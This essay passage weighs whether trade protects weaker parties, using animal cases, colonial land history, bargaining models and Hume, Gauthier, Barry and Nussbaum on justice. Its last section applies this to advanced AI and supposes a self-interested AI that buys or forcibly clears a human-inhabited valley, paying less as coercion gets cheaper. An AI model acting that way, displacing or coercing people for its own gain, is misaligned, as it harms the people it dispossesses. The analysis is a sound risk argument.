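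Leca and colleagues studied macaques that barter without such training. About 333 long-tailed macaques live around Bali's Uluwatu Temple, which had 1.5 million tourists in 2015. They steal glasses, hats, shoes and phones from visitors and return them when someone, usually temple staff, offers food. The researchers filmed these encounters on 273 days over a year. Earlier work found that about half of the identified macaques stole and just over a third both stole and bartered. The practice has probably existed for at least 30 years.

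People don't pay for everything the macaques take. The researchers ranked the objects by how often a theft led someone to try to barter:

| Stolen object | Thefts after which someone tried to barter |
|---|---|
| Empty containers, such as phone cases and bottles | 8.4% |
| Accessories, such as hairpins and keyrings | 16.3% |
| Hats | 74.3% |
| Shoes | 75.8% |
| Glasses | 90.6% |
| Phones, cameras and wallets | 98.7% |

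In a sample of these encounters, glasses made up about 11% of the objects that macaques could have grabbed but about 39% of those they tried to take. The macaques may target glasses because they know people will trade food for them, or simply because glasses are easy to snatch. They got glasses in 83% of attempts but shoes in only half, and they seldom went for phones and wallets, although these nearly always led to an offer. The bargaining is better evidence that macaques know what objects are worth to people. Leca and colleagues found that older macaques linked the value of what they held to the amount and kind of food they would accept. Success also varied with age, which suggests that macaques learn to barter through practice.

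The macaques' bargaining may not be purely economic. *Cohort dominance rank and "robbing and bartering" among subadult male long-tailed macaques* treats the time between the theft and the exchange, when the macaque holds or plays with the object, as important in its own right. Even so, a macaque that turns down one piece of food and waits for a better one understands a good deal about exchange.

A macaque that trades a visitor's glasses back doesn't necessarily understand property. In a comment on Econlib's *Should We Reexamine Adam Smith's Views of Animals*, Jon Murphy argues that real exchange requires the idea that "this is mine, that yours" and a sense that there are right and wrong ways to acquire things. The macaques seem to do without this idea, yet visitors still get their glasses back. Two parties can therefore strike a bargain without agreeing on who owns what, though a stable peace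 between them probably requires more than that.

The macaques can leave or refuse to barter whenever they like, but it is hard to see how bartering protects them. A visitor who buys back his own glasses would have been better off if the macaque had never been there. The same is true of Barnett's mosquitoes and of ants that charge a dollar to leave a kitchen. A party that sells only an end to the harm it does gives its customers a reason to get rid of it as well as a reason to pay. The macaques also don't depend on bartering, because the temple staff give them fruit and vegetables every day.

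### Ants and bees on farms

People have put ants to work without being able to talk to them. Grace mentions in her appendix that farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400. In southern China, growers put weaver ant nests in their citrus trees, where the ants hunt the insects that damage the fruit. The growers don't have to explain anything, because the ants would hunt in any tree they lived in.

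The orchard example both supports and limits Grace's claim. Without communication, people can use ants only for work that ants already do, and only by moving the nest to where the work is needed, which rules out most of the jobs on her list. But the example also shows that a useful animal needn't become a trading partner. The ants get a tree full of prey, which they might well have found for themselves, and a grower who buys a good insecticide no longer has a reason to keep them.

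Honeybees do similar work on a much larger scale. Fruit and almond growers rent hives for a few weeks to pollinate their crops, and the rent goes to the beekeeper. The bees get nectar, shelter and whatever else the beekeeper thinks will keep the colony productive. In return, the beekeeper takes honey, often replacing it with syrup, and may kill the queen if the colony is too aggressive.

A bee colony that finds its hive unsuitable may swarm and settle somewhere else, so the beekeeper has to keep the hive attractive. This gives the bees a little bargaining power, although they don't know it. Beekeepers try to reduce that power by managing hives to prevent swarming and by breeding calmer bees.

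Beekeepers also communicate with bees in a limited sense, by sending them a false signal. When a beekeeper blows smoke into a hive, the bees react as if a forest fire were coming. They fill up on honey to carry away, and a bee full of honey is less likely to sting. Ant poison also relies on a false signal, because the ants take the bait for ordinary food. People know enough about both insects to deceive them, but not yet enough to offer them a trade.

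### Who gets paid

Grace is right that poor communication prevents some exchanges that would benefit both sides, though the wild partnerships show that very little communication can be enough. A honeyguide's call or a dolphin's dive shows people where to go, and neither side has to understand the other's mind. But communication doesn't explain why some useful animals keep a share of what they produce while others get only food and shelter. People own dogs and not honeyguides, even though they understand dogs far better.

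*The ability of artisanal fishers to recognize the dolphins they cooperate with* lists dogs, falcons and cormorants as animals that people have trained to help them find food, whereas partnerships that benefit both people and wild animals are much rarer. Cormorants and dolphins both help people catch fish, but a cormorant is small enough to keep on a boat, and its owner can tie a cord round its neck so that it can't swallow the larger fish. Fishers on Brazilian beaches can't restrain dolphins in this way, so the dolphins eat what they catch.

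| Animal | How much of the exchange it seems to understand | Can it leave? | Does taking part protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeyguide | That following people leads to wax | Yes | A little, while people want its help |
| Dolphin | When and where to signal | Yes | Somewhat, from the fishers who value it |
| Monkey trained to use tokens | That a token buys food | No | No, the laboratory's rules do |
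| Uluwatu macaque | That some objects buy better food | Yes | Probably not |
| Ants in an orchard | Probably nothing | Yes | Only while the grower wants them |
| Honeybees in a rented hive | Probably nothing | With difficulty | The colony, while it is productive |

Being able to leave helps an animal mainly when people want something they can't get without the animal. The macaques can leave, but few visitors whose glasses they have taken would mind if they did. The dolphins can leave too, and they find fish that nobody else can find. If an animal is useful but can't leave, its owner has a reason to keep it alive, but only while it is useful and only on the owner's terms.

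Barnett's distinction between power and coordination therefore overlooks how the two interact. Without any coordination, people can only use an animal's natural habits, avoid it or kill it. Once they can coordinate with it, their power over it largely determines whether they pay it or own it. Better communication can even make the animal worse off, because people who know what it wants and fears can train, trick and breed it more easily. Ants that understood English might get $5 a day for cleaning the cafeteria, but they would also be much easier to lead into a trap.

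## When colonists bought land and when they took it

Unlike Grace's ants, Native Americans could make offers, understand prices and keep agreements. Europeans dealt with them for centuries and still ended up with most of their land. In the argument about AI, one side claims that Europe did not grow rich by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The other replies that Europeans bought furs, deerskins and land from them on a large scale.

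Both claims are largely true. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an essay hostile to the federal government, puts the total paid for Indian land by the twentieth century at about $800 million. It also quotes the economist Jennifer Roback, who wrote that the fur trade was profitable and war was costly. But fur traders needed Indian hunters to stay and keep hunting, while farmers wanted the land without them and had no further use for the sellers once they had it. Land purchases are trade, but they are odd evidence that trade lets a weaker people keep its land.

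Britain's colonies provide a better test, because Britain dealt with some of the peoples it colonised and refused to deal with others.

### Buying in America, taking in Australia

In *Why Terra Nullius?* (2005), the legal historian Stuart Banner compares British land policy in North America, New Zealand and Australia. In North America, colonists commonly bought land, and in 1763 the Crown declared that land the Indians had not sold was still theirs and that only the Crown could buy it. In New Zealand, Britain signed a treaty in 1840 that recognised the Maori as owners. In Australia, Britain treated the whole continent as *terra nullius*, land that belonged to nobody, and this remained the law until 1992.

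British officials had not planned to treat Australia differently. In 1768 the government told James Cook to take possession of inhabited places only with the consent of the people there. In the 1780s, looking for somewhere to send convicts, it first tried to buy an island in the Gambia River. A local chief agreed to sell for £7 10s a year, but other leading men disputed his right to sell it, and winning them over took £375 worth of goods, equal to fifty years' rent. Even so, the government dropped the island only because it was worried about disease.

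The reports that Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks brought back from Australia changed its mind. Much of what they reported soon turned out to be wrong:

| What officials believed before settlement | What colonists later found |
|---|---|
| There were very few people, and probably none inland | There were far more, inland as well as on the coast; modern estimates are 1 to 1.5 million |
| They did not farm, so they could not own land | They did not farm, but groups had boundaries and some individuals inherited land |
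| They would not fight | They resisted little at first; later some groups held out for a time |
| They wanted nothing the British had | By 1835 some were accepting blankets and knives in a land deal |

Each belief made buying seem less necessary or less possible. European writers had long taught that property in land began with agriculture, so people who only hunted and gathered seemed to have nothing to sell. Cook's crew left goods in Aboriginal huts and found them untouched. Banks concluded that nobody could buy the land because "there was nothing we could offer that they would take". He also told a government committee that 500 men would certainly not meet serious resistance. In 1787 the government no longer asked for anyone's consent when it told Arthur Phillip, the first governor of New South Wales, to secure his settlement against attack and start farming.

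Cook and Banks saw a small part of the coast and guessed at the rest, much like the quick survey that misses good partners because they are hard to recognise. But colonists in Australia soon had evidence that Aboriginal people owned land. David Collins, the colony's first judge, recorded that a man named Bennelong owned an island near Sydney Cove that had been his father's and that he meant to leave to a friend. In 1807 the outgoing governor, Philip Gidley King, told his successor that he had always considered Aboriginal people "the real Proprietors of the Soil".

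The policy survived because by then every colonist's title depended on it. In 1835 a group led by John Batman agreed to buy more than half a million acres from tribes near Port Phillip Bay for yearly payments of blankets, knives, clothing and other goods. The government refused to recognise the agreement. Its lawyers argued that private buyers had long been forbidden to purchase land from indigenous people in British colonies, so the deal was void regardless of who owned the land. The same rule applied in North America, but there the Crown bought land itself, which it would not do in Australia. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, added that recognising the purchase would undermine all property in New South Wales, since every title came from a Crown grant.

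Banner points out that the reverse had happened in New England, where the imperial government tried in the 1680s to cancel titles based on purchases from Indians. The colonists who held those titles protested until it backed down. In both places, landowners defended the policy that had given them their land. By the time the British recognized Aboriginal people as occupants, colonists already held titles to the land.

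Even an order from London made little difference in South Australia. In 1835 the Colonial Office told the commission planning the colony to respect Aboriginal ownership of land. The commission promised to protect that ownership "wherever such right may be found to exist", but the colony never bought any land from Aboriginal people. Instead, it let an official reserve small plots for them.

### Farming, force and foreign rivals

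The belief about farming seems to matter least of those Banner describes, because the United States later bought land from nomadic tribes on the Great Plains that did not farm. Banner attributes this partly to habit and partly to the expense of war. Henry Knox, the first American secretary of war, had advised Congress that it might be wise to pay a small sum for a claim that could otherwise lead to much bloodshed and far more expense. By the same reasoning, officials had little reason to pay a people they thought unable to fight.

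Who arrived first also mattered. The earliest British settlers in North America and New Zealand came in small, weak groups that could not have seized much land, so they bought it. A large, armed government expedition founded the Australian colony. If whalers and missionaries had settled there first, they might have bought land too, and later colonists would have had a reason to defend those purchases.

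An alternative explanation is earlier contact and foreign competition. The Maori had dealt with whalers, traders and missionaries for decades before the treaty of 1840, so British officials knew much more about them than Banks had known about Aboriginal people. French settlers were also on their way to New Zealand that year. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) explains that the early American republic had little money and no standing army, and feared that Indian nations would side with a European power against it. The possibility of such an alliance gave Indian nations an outside option.

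Competition between colonial powers cannot explain the difference by itself, because a foreign rival helps the inhabitants only if they can sell to it or fight beside it. Otherwise, its presence may simply encourage a colonial power to claim land sooner. French ships under La Pérouse reached Botany Bay within days of the British fleet in January 1788, but Aboriginal people had no trade or alliance with the French, and the ships' arrival did not help them.

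Three places are too few to separate these causes, especially since a people with long experience of Europeans was also more likely to own guns and have allies. But most of the causes worked by making land harder to take. In the earlier comparison of trading and taking, they raised *C*, the cost of taking, and had little effect on *T*, the gain from trade.

### Raid or trade

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) turned this reasoning into a model of relations between Native Americans and white settlers. As the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* explains, the model borrows the tools economists use for legal disputes. Each side decides whether to press its claim to a piece of land or drop it. If both press, they either negotiate or fight. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so it is puzzling that they ever fight, just as it is puzzling that people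 go to court when they could settle.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the land is worth 100 to each side, the settlers have a 60% chance of winning a war for it, and a war costs each side 10. The settlers can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so they will pay up to 50 for the land. The tribe can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so it will accept anything above 30. Both sides therefore gain from a sale at any price between 30 and 50, and the 20 between those prices is what they save in total by not fighting.

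| | Most the settlers will pay | Least the tribe will accept | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays for its own war | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Taxpayers elsewhere pay for the settlers' war | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| The tribe thinks its own chance is 60%, not 40% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both sides agree that the settlers' chance is 90% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If negotiating costs 15, the two sides make a deal in the first and last cases and fight in the other two. Anything that raises this cost therefore makes war more likely. Anderson and McChesney thought unclear land rights had this effect, according to *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, published in The American Conservative and written by a fellow of a free-market research institute. Eastern tribes mostly farmed, and their neighbours recognised which land was theirs. Plains tribes followed the bison, so a buyer could not be sure who was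 entitled to sell.

In the model, a standing army subsidizes war. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. After the Mexican War of the 1840s, they could increasingly call on professional soldiers funded by taxpayers across the country, as in the second row. Anderson and McChesney add that professional soldiers may gain from war even when the population as a whole loses. Battles justified the army's budget and won its officers promotion.

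Anderson and McChesney's counts of treaties and battles fit this account. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties with Indians far outnumbered battles, according to a summary by the journalist John Tierney quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. The summary adds that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and that after the army expanded in the Civil War, battles rose sharply and treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney also tried to allow for changes in population and newly settled land. The Mises Institute reports that they estimated the army created during the Mexican War added almost 12 battles a year and the build-up before and during the Civil War added about 25.

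The timing is less neat than this suggests. According to Windisch (2018), a disastrous defeat in the Ohio Country in the 1790s persuaded American politicians that a standing army might be the only way to save the republic. So the country had accepted the idea about half a century before the Mexican War, although the army stayed small. Many other things changed after 1840. The United States acquired the far West, prospectors found gold in California, and railways brought in settlers much faster than wagons had.

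Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, tested some of these explanations on monthly records of fighting in the West from 1869 to 1890. They used recessions in Britain to isolate the effect of immigration, because a British recession sent people to America for reasons unrelated to the frontier. Immigration combined with access to railways raised the probability of conflict by about 46%, while the size of the army had no significant effect. This is good evidence that pressure for land mattered, but weaker evidence against Anderson and McChesney, because by 1869 the army already existed and settlers could already call on it. Later changes in its size are little evidence of what happened when Congress first provided it.

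The expense of coercion could also help the people being coerced. During the Civil War the army marched about 8,000 Navajo to a camp 300 miles away, where at least a quarter of them died. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo recount in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* that Congress let the survivors go home in 1868 because it found the camp too expensive to run.

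### Purchases made under threat

The last row of the table shows the main difficulty with counting treaties as trade, which is that the count doesn't reflect the price. When the settlers' chance of winning rises from 60% to 90%, the two sides still sign a treaty, but the price falls from between 30 and 50 to between 0 and 20.

Wood's thesis, *The elasticity of force* (1992), written for a committee that Anderson chaired, concluded that the government used its military superiority to reduce what it paid for Indian land. Carlos and colleagues report that Arthur Spirling analyzed the wording of nearly 600 treaties and agreements and found that they grew steadily harsher over the nineteenth century. In some places the government renegotiated a cession as many as five times, often after breaking the earlier terms.

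Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo object that "raid" and "trade" were never separate choices. In their model, the settlers choose how much violence to use before they make an offer. The Indigenous people decide how much to resist, the settlers name a price, and the Indigenous people accept it or go to war. They accept any offer of at least *B*/(*γλ*), where *B* is the value of the land to them and *λ* is the level of violence, which is at least 1. *γ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the Indigenous people depend on the settlers' economy, and so value what the settlers pay with.

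If the land is worth 100 to its people and *γ* is a half, they will refuse anything under 200 when *λ* is 1. When *λ* is 4 they will accept 50, and if they also become wholly dependent on settlers' goods they will accept 25. Violence therefore benefits settlers even when they fully intend to buy, because it lowers the price. Besides killing, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo count dense settlement along a border as violence, because it drove off game and spread disease.

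The model assumes much of this result, since it makes the settlers' chance of winning a war depend only on their own earlier violence. The objection does not refute Anderson and McChesney's logic, in which the threat of war also sets the price, but it does refute the reassuring reading of their treaty counts. A treaty is evidence that both sides preferred signing to fighting, which can be true even when one side gives up its land under threat, as in a robbery.

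The law also limited what tribes could earn by selling. From 1790 no sale of Indian land was valid except by a treaty with the United States, and in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court confirmed that private buyers could not get good title from a tribe. This protected tribes from some swindlers but left them with only one buyer. The $800 million comes to about 42 cents an acre across the 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous United States. The government did not pay for all of that land, so the average price of the land it bought was higher. From 1820 it sold public land to settlers for at least $1.25 an acre.

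In 1871 Congress forbade new treaties with Indian nations, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate had approved. Land still changed hands through statutes and presidential orders, so the end of treaties does not mean that negotiation ended. Treaties could not have outnumbered battles after 1871, however peaceful the frontier had been.

Counting battles is just as misleading. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in Georgia. The Cherokee Nation protested that the treaty was invalid, and Carlos and colleagues agree that it was invalid under both Cherokee and American law. The army marched the Cherokee west anyway. A table of treaties and battles would count the treaty as trade and omit the march. Friedman (2014) notes that the Seminoles fought long wars to stay on their land, whereas the removal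 of the Choctaw involved relatively little violence. The Choctaw still lost their land, after more than a century of trade.

### The Choctaw and the deerskin trade

The Choctaw lived in what is now Mississippi and sold deerskins, the main product of the southern fur trade, to Europeans who made them into leather goods. In return the Choctaw got cloth, guns, powder and metal tools. In the first half of the eighteenth century, France and Britain both wanted their skins and their support in war, so the Choctaw could use the rivalry to bargain. People hope this kind of trade will protect a weaker party, because the traders needed living hunters with plenty of forest.

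That position weakened for several reasons. France gave up its territory in the region in 1763, which removed one of the bidders. Traders sold goods on credit, and hunters killed more deer to pay for them. By the early nineteenth century deer were scarce, and hunters could no longer bring in enough skins to cover their debts. Meanwhile cotton was making the land more valuable to planters.

American officials saw the debts as a way to get land. In 1803 President Jefferson wrote privately to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then be willing to give up land to pay it off. Two years later the Choctaw signed a treaty ceding about four million acres. The United States paid $50,500, a little over a cent an acre, and promised $3,000 a year. Of the initial payment, $48,000 went to settle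 debts to merchants and claims for damaged property.

In 1830 the Choctaw signed away the last of their land east of the Mississippi. Most of them moved west over the next few years, and many died of cold and disease on the way.

Trade protected the Choctaw while it was worth more than their land and they had a choice of customers. Later it left them worse off than if they had never traded, because they depended on imported goods and owed money for them. The deerskin trade was not the only thing that changed, and even without debts the Choctaw might have lost the same land to cotton planters by 1830. But the debts let the United States get four million acres in 1805 without a war, at a price the Choctaw would hardly have accepted if they had been free to refuse.

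### Being ignored and being outbargained

Australia is the closest example of a people losing its land because the stronger side never dealt with it. Officials knew that Aboriginal people existed, but after brief observation they dismissed them as owners and partners. Banner thinks that Britain might have recognised Aboriginal property if it had known more from the start. If he is right, being better understood by the British would have helped Aboriginal people a great deal, but only before the first colonists took up land. Even then, Britain would probably have paid little for the land, because officials also believed that Aboriginal people could not fight.

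It was already clear that the Cherokee could be good partners. They farmed, produced a surplus, and argued their case in American courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and the federal government said it could not protect them. Georgia wanted the land more than it wanted the Cherokee as partners, because settlers were after the farmland and prospectors had found gold on it.

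Officials also pressed Indigenous communities in Michigan to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Some of those who stayed bought land at public sales with the yearly payments they received for land they had already ceded. Carlos and colleagues suggest that the Michigan communities resisted removal more successfully because the soil and climate attracted fewer settlers. Like the Cherokee, they had treaties, which had given them money and some legal standing, but these seem to have helped mainly because nobody wanted the land badly enough to override them.

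California combined both kinds of failure. In 1851 and early 1852 federal commissioners signed 18 treaties with more than 100 Indian nations, which agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties. One of California's senators said that the reservations included mineral land, and that the whole army could not keep miners out once digging there became profitable. The Senate then sealed the treaties, which stayed secret until 1905. A separate law gave anyone with a title from Spain or Mexico two years to register it. No tribe did, and in 1853 the government took all the land, including the part it had promised to leave them.

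## Justice toward those who cannot resist

British officials expected no serious resistance in Australia, and they took the land without offering anything for it. A generation earlier, the Scottish philosopher David Hume had described the same kind of relationship in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing against their masters' wishes. They would have to give up whatever people wanted, and human compassion would be their only protection.

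### Why the creatures could own nothing

Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean respect for property, and he thinks this is a duty only because it is useful. To support this, he imagines situations in which respecting property would do no good, and concludes that the duty lapses in them. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, nobody would bother to call anything theirs, just as nobody owns the air. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them without asking whose it is. A good man who ends up among bandits may arm himself with anybody's sword.

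Hume thinks justice lapses with the powerless creatures too. When people are roughly equal in strength, each gives up taking from the others and gets security in return. The economist Robert Sugden spells this out in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2019). A rule is a convention in Hume's sense if everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as others do. Everyone must also be better off than they would be with no rule. Suppose people can take goods worth 10 from the creatures, who can take nothing back. Under a rule of property, people would lose that 10 and gain no security they didn't already have, so they have no reason to adopt it. Without a rule, they get *R* − *C*, the net gain from taking, whereas the trade theorem assumes they get zero.

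Hume says that justice arises from public utility, and a rule of property would be extremely useful to the creatures. He can call the rule useless only by leaving them out of the public, on the ground that society requires "a degree of equality". This step is weak because he asserts the requirement without arguing for it.

Hume says that people are plainly in this position with regard to animals. He is more careful about American Indians, writing that the superiority of Europeans "tempted us to imagine" that the same was true of them, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording implies that the Europeans were mistaken, although Sugden finds it hard to tell how Hume would have shown that their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. Hume could have pointed out that many Indian nations could make their resentment felt, since France and Britain were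 still competing for them as allies.

Hume's last example is women, whom men in many nations reduced to a similar slavery and barred from owning property. Men are strong enough to maintain this as long as they act together, but he thinks women can usually "break the confederacy" by charm and persuasion and come to share men's rights.

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), argues that Hume had women in mind throughout the passage. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had not made equality of power a condition of justice, but it had discussed the special duties of chastity that society imposes on women. It was natural for him to ask next whether women could be parties to the conventions that imposed these duties. Baier also points out that people can have rights under rules they had no part in making, as children do. She thinks the most charitable reading is that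 the powerless can't depend on the rules of the strong to protect them. This is more plausible than the claim that they can have no rights, and it is enough for a critic of the trade argument.

Salter (2012), in *Hume and mutual advantage*, also defends Hume against the charge that he justified seizing the land of defenceless peoples. Salter argues that mutual advantage is only one part of Hume's theory, the part that explains how property and promise-keeping began. That may clear Hume, but the mutual-advantage part is the one that bears on how a dominant agent would behave.

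### Power to resist and something to offer

Hume's condition for justice is the power to resist, whereas the trade argument requires the weaker party to have something to offer. The women in his example had a great deal to offer men, who could hardly have managed without them. Men still enslaved them, because they could benefit from the women's work without agreeing to any terms.

A party may also be able to resist but have nothing to offer. Suppose a landlord wants two farms, each worth 10 to him. The family on one farm has nothing to sell, but if he evicted them they would burn down his barns, which are worth 12. He would lose 2 by taking the farm, so he leaves them alone. The other family weaves cloth and can't resist. If trading with them would bring him 6, he evicts them because he gains 4 more that way.

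The women who break the confederacy win over individual men, rather than overpowering men or outbidding a rival supplier. This works because men's power over women depends on men acting together. It would be much harder against a single dominant agent, or against a group whose members always agree.

Hume wrote that once separate societies begin to deal with one another for "mutual convenience and advantage", the boundaries of justice grow to include them. But his account of the powerless creatures suggests that trade gives both sides a reason to want rules only if the stronger one can't get the same goods by command.

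### Gauthier's morality by agreement

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from rational choice alone. As Margaret Moore explains, he starts with people who care only about getting what they want and aims to show that moral rules serve their interests. If he succeeds, he can easily explain why anyone should obey the rules.

Two farmers illustrate the method. Each can help with the other's harvest, which leaves the helper 2 worse off and the other 5 better off. If both help, each gains 3. But whatever the other does, each is 2 better off staying at home, so two farmers who always take the best available option both gain nothing. Gauthier recommends being a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps to mutually beneficial terms with people who can be expected to do the same. Such farmers help each other and gain 3 each, while known cheats get no help.

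This works only if cheats are fairly easy to recognise. Suppose that everyone else is a constrained maximizer and that these farmers always recognise one another. A cheat who fools them a proportion *q* of the time gains 5*q* on average, which is more than 3 if *q* is above 60%. So a party that is much better at deceiving than its partners are at detecting deception may do better by cheating, even when the partners have a lot to offer.

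Gauthier's moral rules are the ones rational people would agree on in a hypothetical bargain. He added what he called the Lockean proviso so that people couldn't profit in this bargain from earlier robbery. Wikipedia's article on *Morals by Agreement* summarises it as a ban on bettering one's own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. The proviso requires what the trade theorem assumes, that nobody ends up worse off than if there had been no interaction. But Gauthier justifies it by the benefits of cooperating, so it doesn't protect anyone the strong don't wish to cooperate with.

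Suppose a third farmer has been bedridden since birth. A farmer who helps with his harvest loses 2 and gets nothing in return, so the other two have no reason to include him in their agreement. Gauthier accepted this consequence. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

According to Wikipedia, Gauthier held that cooperation can be expected to benefit everyone only if the parties' abilities are roughly equal or complementary, and that moral constraints don't protect horses. A horse's strength complements its owner's skill, but the owner can make the horse pull a cart without accepting any limits on how he treats it.

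### The objections of Barry and Nussbaum

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected that such theories describe a bargain rather than justice. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), a section of his book *Theories of Justice*, he argued that if morality is a practice of mutually advantageous restraint, people can't owe animals anything directly. A person might still have a duty not to hurt a neighbour's dog, but he would owe it to the neighbour. Barry thought this was plainly wrong, because once we accept that bears suffer when people set dogs on them for sport, we have enough reason to condemn the sport, whether or not bears could benefit us in return.

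Barry preferred to ask what would withstand impartial appraisal. One way to do this, used by the American philosopher John Rawls, is to imagine people choosing rules without knowing who they will be. Barry saw no reason in principle to limit this to humans. The negotiators could meet on Noah's Ark without knowing their own species, although he doubted that people would learn much from imagining this. He thought it was enough to give animals' interests almost any weight, since even that would require large changes in farming and research.

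A defender of mutual advantage could say that animals will be protected indirectly by people's sympathy for them. Barry answered that this sympathy varies greatly across times and places and goes mostly to pets. He added that most of the suffering people cause animals is a by-product of pursuing profit or scientific publications. The people responsible need not be cruel, so appeals against cruelty may have little effect on them.

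In *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003), Martha Nussbaum describes Sesha, a woman in her late twenties with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disability, who loves music and hugs her parents but will never walk, talk or read. Nussbaum argues that theories that treat justice as a contract for mutual advantage among rough equals can consider someone like Sesha only after the contractors have designed society's basic institutions. She makes the same objection to Rawls, whose contractors don't know their class or talents but do know that they are fully cooperating members of society.

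Gauthier had written that the old are not the main problem, because they have already earned their care by working. Nussbaum replies that everyone is dependent for part of life, and that independence increasingly looks like a temporary phase. She cites a 1998 estimate that nearly one in four American households was caring for a relative or friend over fifty. Self-interested people might therefore agree to support anyone who becomes disabled, as insurance. But this gives them no reason to support Sesha, who was disabled from birth. Nor does it give a dominant agent that never expects to be weak a reason to support anyone.

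Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to show that justice as mutual advantage need not exclude the vulnerable. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he challenges the assumption that only contributors are owed anything. His book *Strategic Justice* (2018) models a society in which helping the vulnerable is a convention. In a simple example of such a convention, each healthy person sometimes needs help worth 10, and helping someone takes effort worth 2. If everyone refuses to help anyone who has turned away a disabled neighbour, a person who turns one away saves effort worth 2 but loses help worth 10, so even selfish people help the disabled.

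Sugden replies that this kind of convention is not mutually advantageous, and that Hume would call the help a duty of humanity, not justice. The healthy people in the example would indeed save money by helping only one another. Whatever we call it, the arrangement protects the vulnerable only where such a convention exists. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the charge that such a theory can't protect the vulnerable, which Vanderschraaf's model answers, from the charge that it doesn't guarantee their protection. The convention also depends on strong people needing one another, since an agent that never needs help has no reason to fear being refused it.

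Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, defends the contract approach more broadly, arguing that it can justify equal moral standing for human persons in some respects and decent treatment for many animals. Even if he is right about what moral agents should accept, a dominant agent might not act on it.

### What the strong ought to do and what they will do

Barry rejected Hume's view as a theory of justice but thought it had "impressive explanatory power" as a theory of when moral constraints will work. It explains why victors enslaved and pillaged the defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated some native peoples, and how humans have treated other animals. David Estlund makes a similar distinction in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?* (2016). He argues that even if mutual advantage limits which rules people come to adopt, it doesn't follow that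 it limits which rules are just.

One can therefore agree with Barry and Nussbaum that the strong ought to respect the weak, and still expect a dominant agent to take what it wants. Their arguments don't make the weaker party's trade more valuable or its land harder to seize. They can change what happens only if they persuade the dominant agent or someone with power over it. Moral arguments do sometimes change how the strong behave. Barry knew several philosophers who became vegetarians after reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. But those readers already cared about suffering, and a purely self-interested agent could accept every step of Singer's argument without changing its behaviour.

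Barry also noted that humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures if they met a species with much better technology. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) reports that Barry thought Hume's view implied that justice would immediately lapse, even between humans. The lapse between humans seems doubtful, because people could still rob and injure one another and would therefore still gain from rules among themselves, at least until the newcomers took everything.

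In that situation, humans would have to rely on what Hume called humanity. Sugden points out that Hume did not regard this as a weaker kind of duty. A father's duty to care for his children is as strict as the duty to repay a debt, and in Hume's day the law required every British parish to support its destitute. But the state could force taxpayers to fund this relief. When nobody can force the strong to be humane, the weak depend on their good will, which by Hume's own account was not enough to protect the Indians.

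Zagorac doubts that humanity is enough even among people who feel it. They may pity strangers but mostly help those close to them, and they put the interests of the weak after their own. They also decide for themselves what is good for the people they help. She takes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a planet whose inhabitants face an ecological disaster. The travellers offer to take them to another planet where life would be just as good, but the inhabitants refuse. The travellers move them anyway, convinced that they are doing good.

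## Whether advanced AI would find humans easy enough to deal with

The British officials who took Australia without paying for it knew almost nothing about the people who lived there. An advanced AI would know humans far better because it would have learned from their writing. It could explain a job to them, understand a counter-offer and keep a record of what both sides had promised. Humans could also keep agreements with it, as they have with each other for thousands of years. Grace argues that poor communication stops people from trading with ants, but it shouldn't stop an AI from trading with people.

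Even people with no useful skills could offer an AI a simple bargain by agreeing to get out of its way. Suppose an AI wants a valley where 10,000 people live, and removing them by force would cost it 500. If they would all leave for a total of 200, the AI saves 300 by paying them. The two sides only have to understand which valley is involved, when the people must leave and how much the AI will pay, so people could take the deal without being able to follow any of the AI's plans.

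An AI that cared only about its own gain would have good reason to look for such bargains, but the people would still lose the valley. The AI would never pay more than the 500 that force would cost, so the most it would pay falls as it gets better at removing people, just as the price of Indian land fell as settlers became more likely to win a war. Trade would let people keep their homes only if the AI wanted something they could not supply after leaving.

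### Cheaper bargaining

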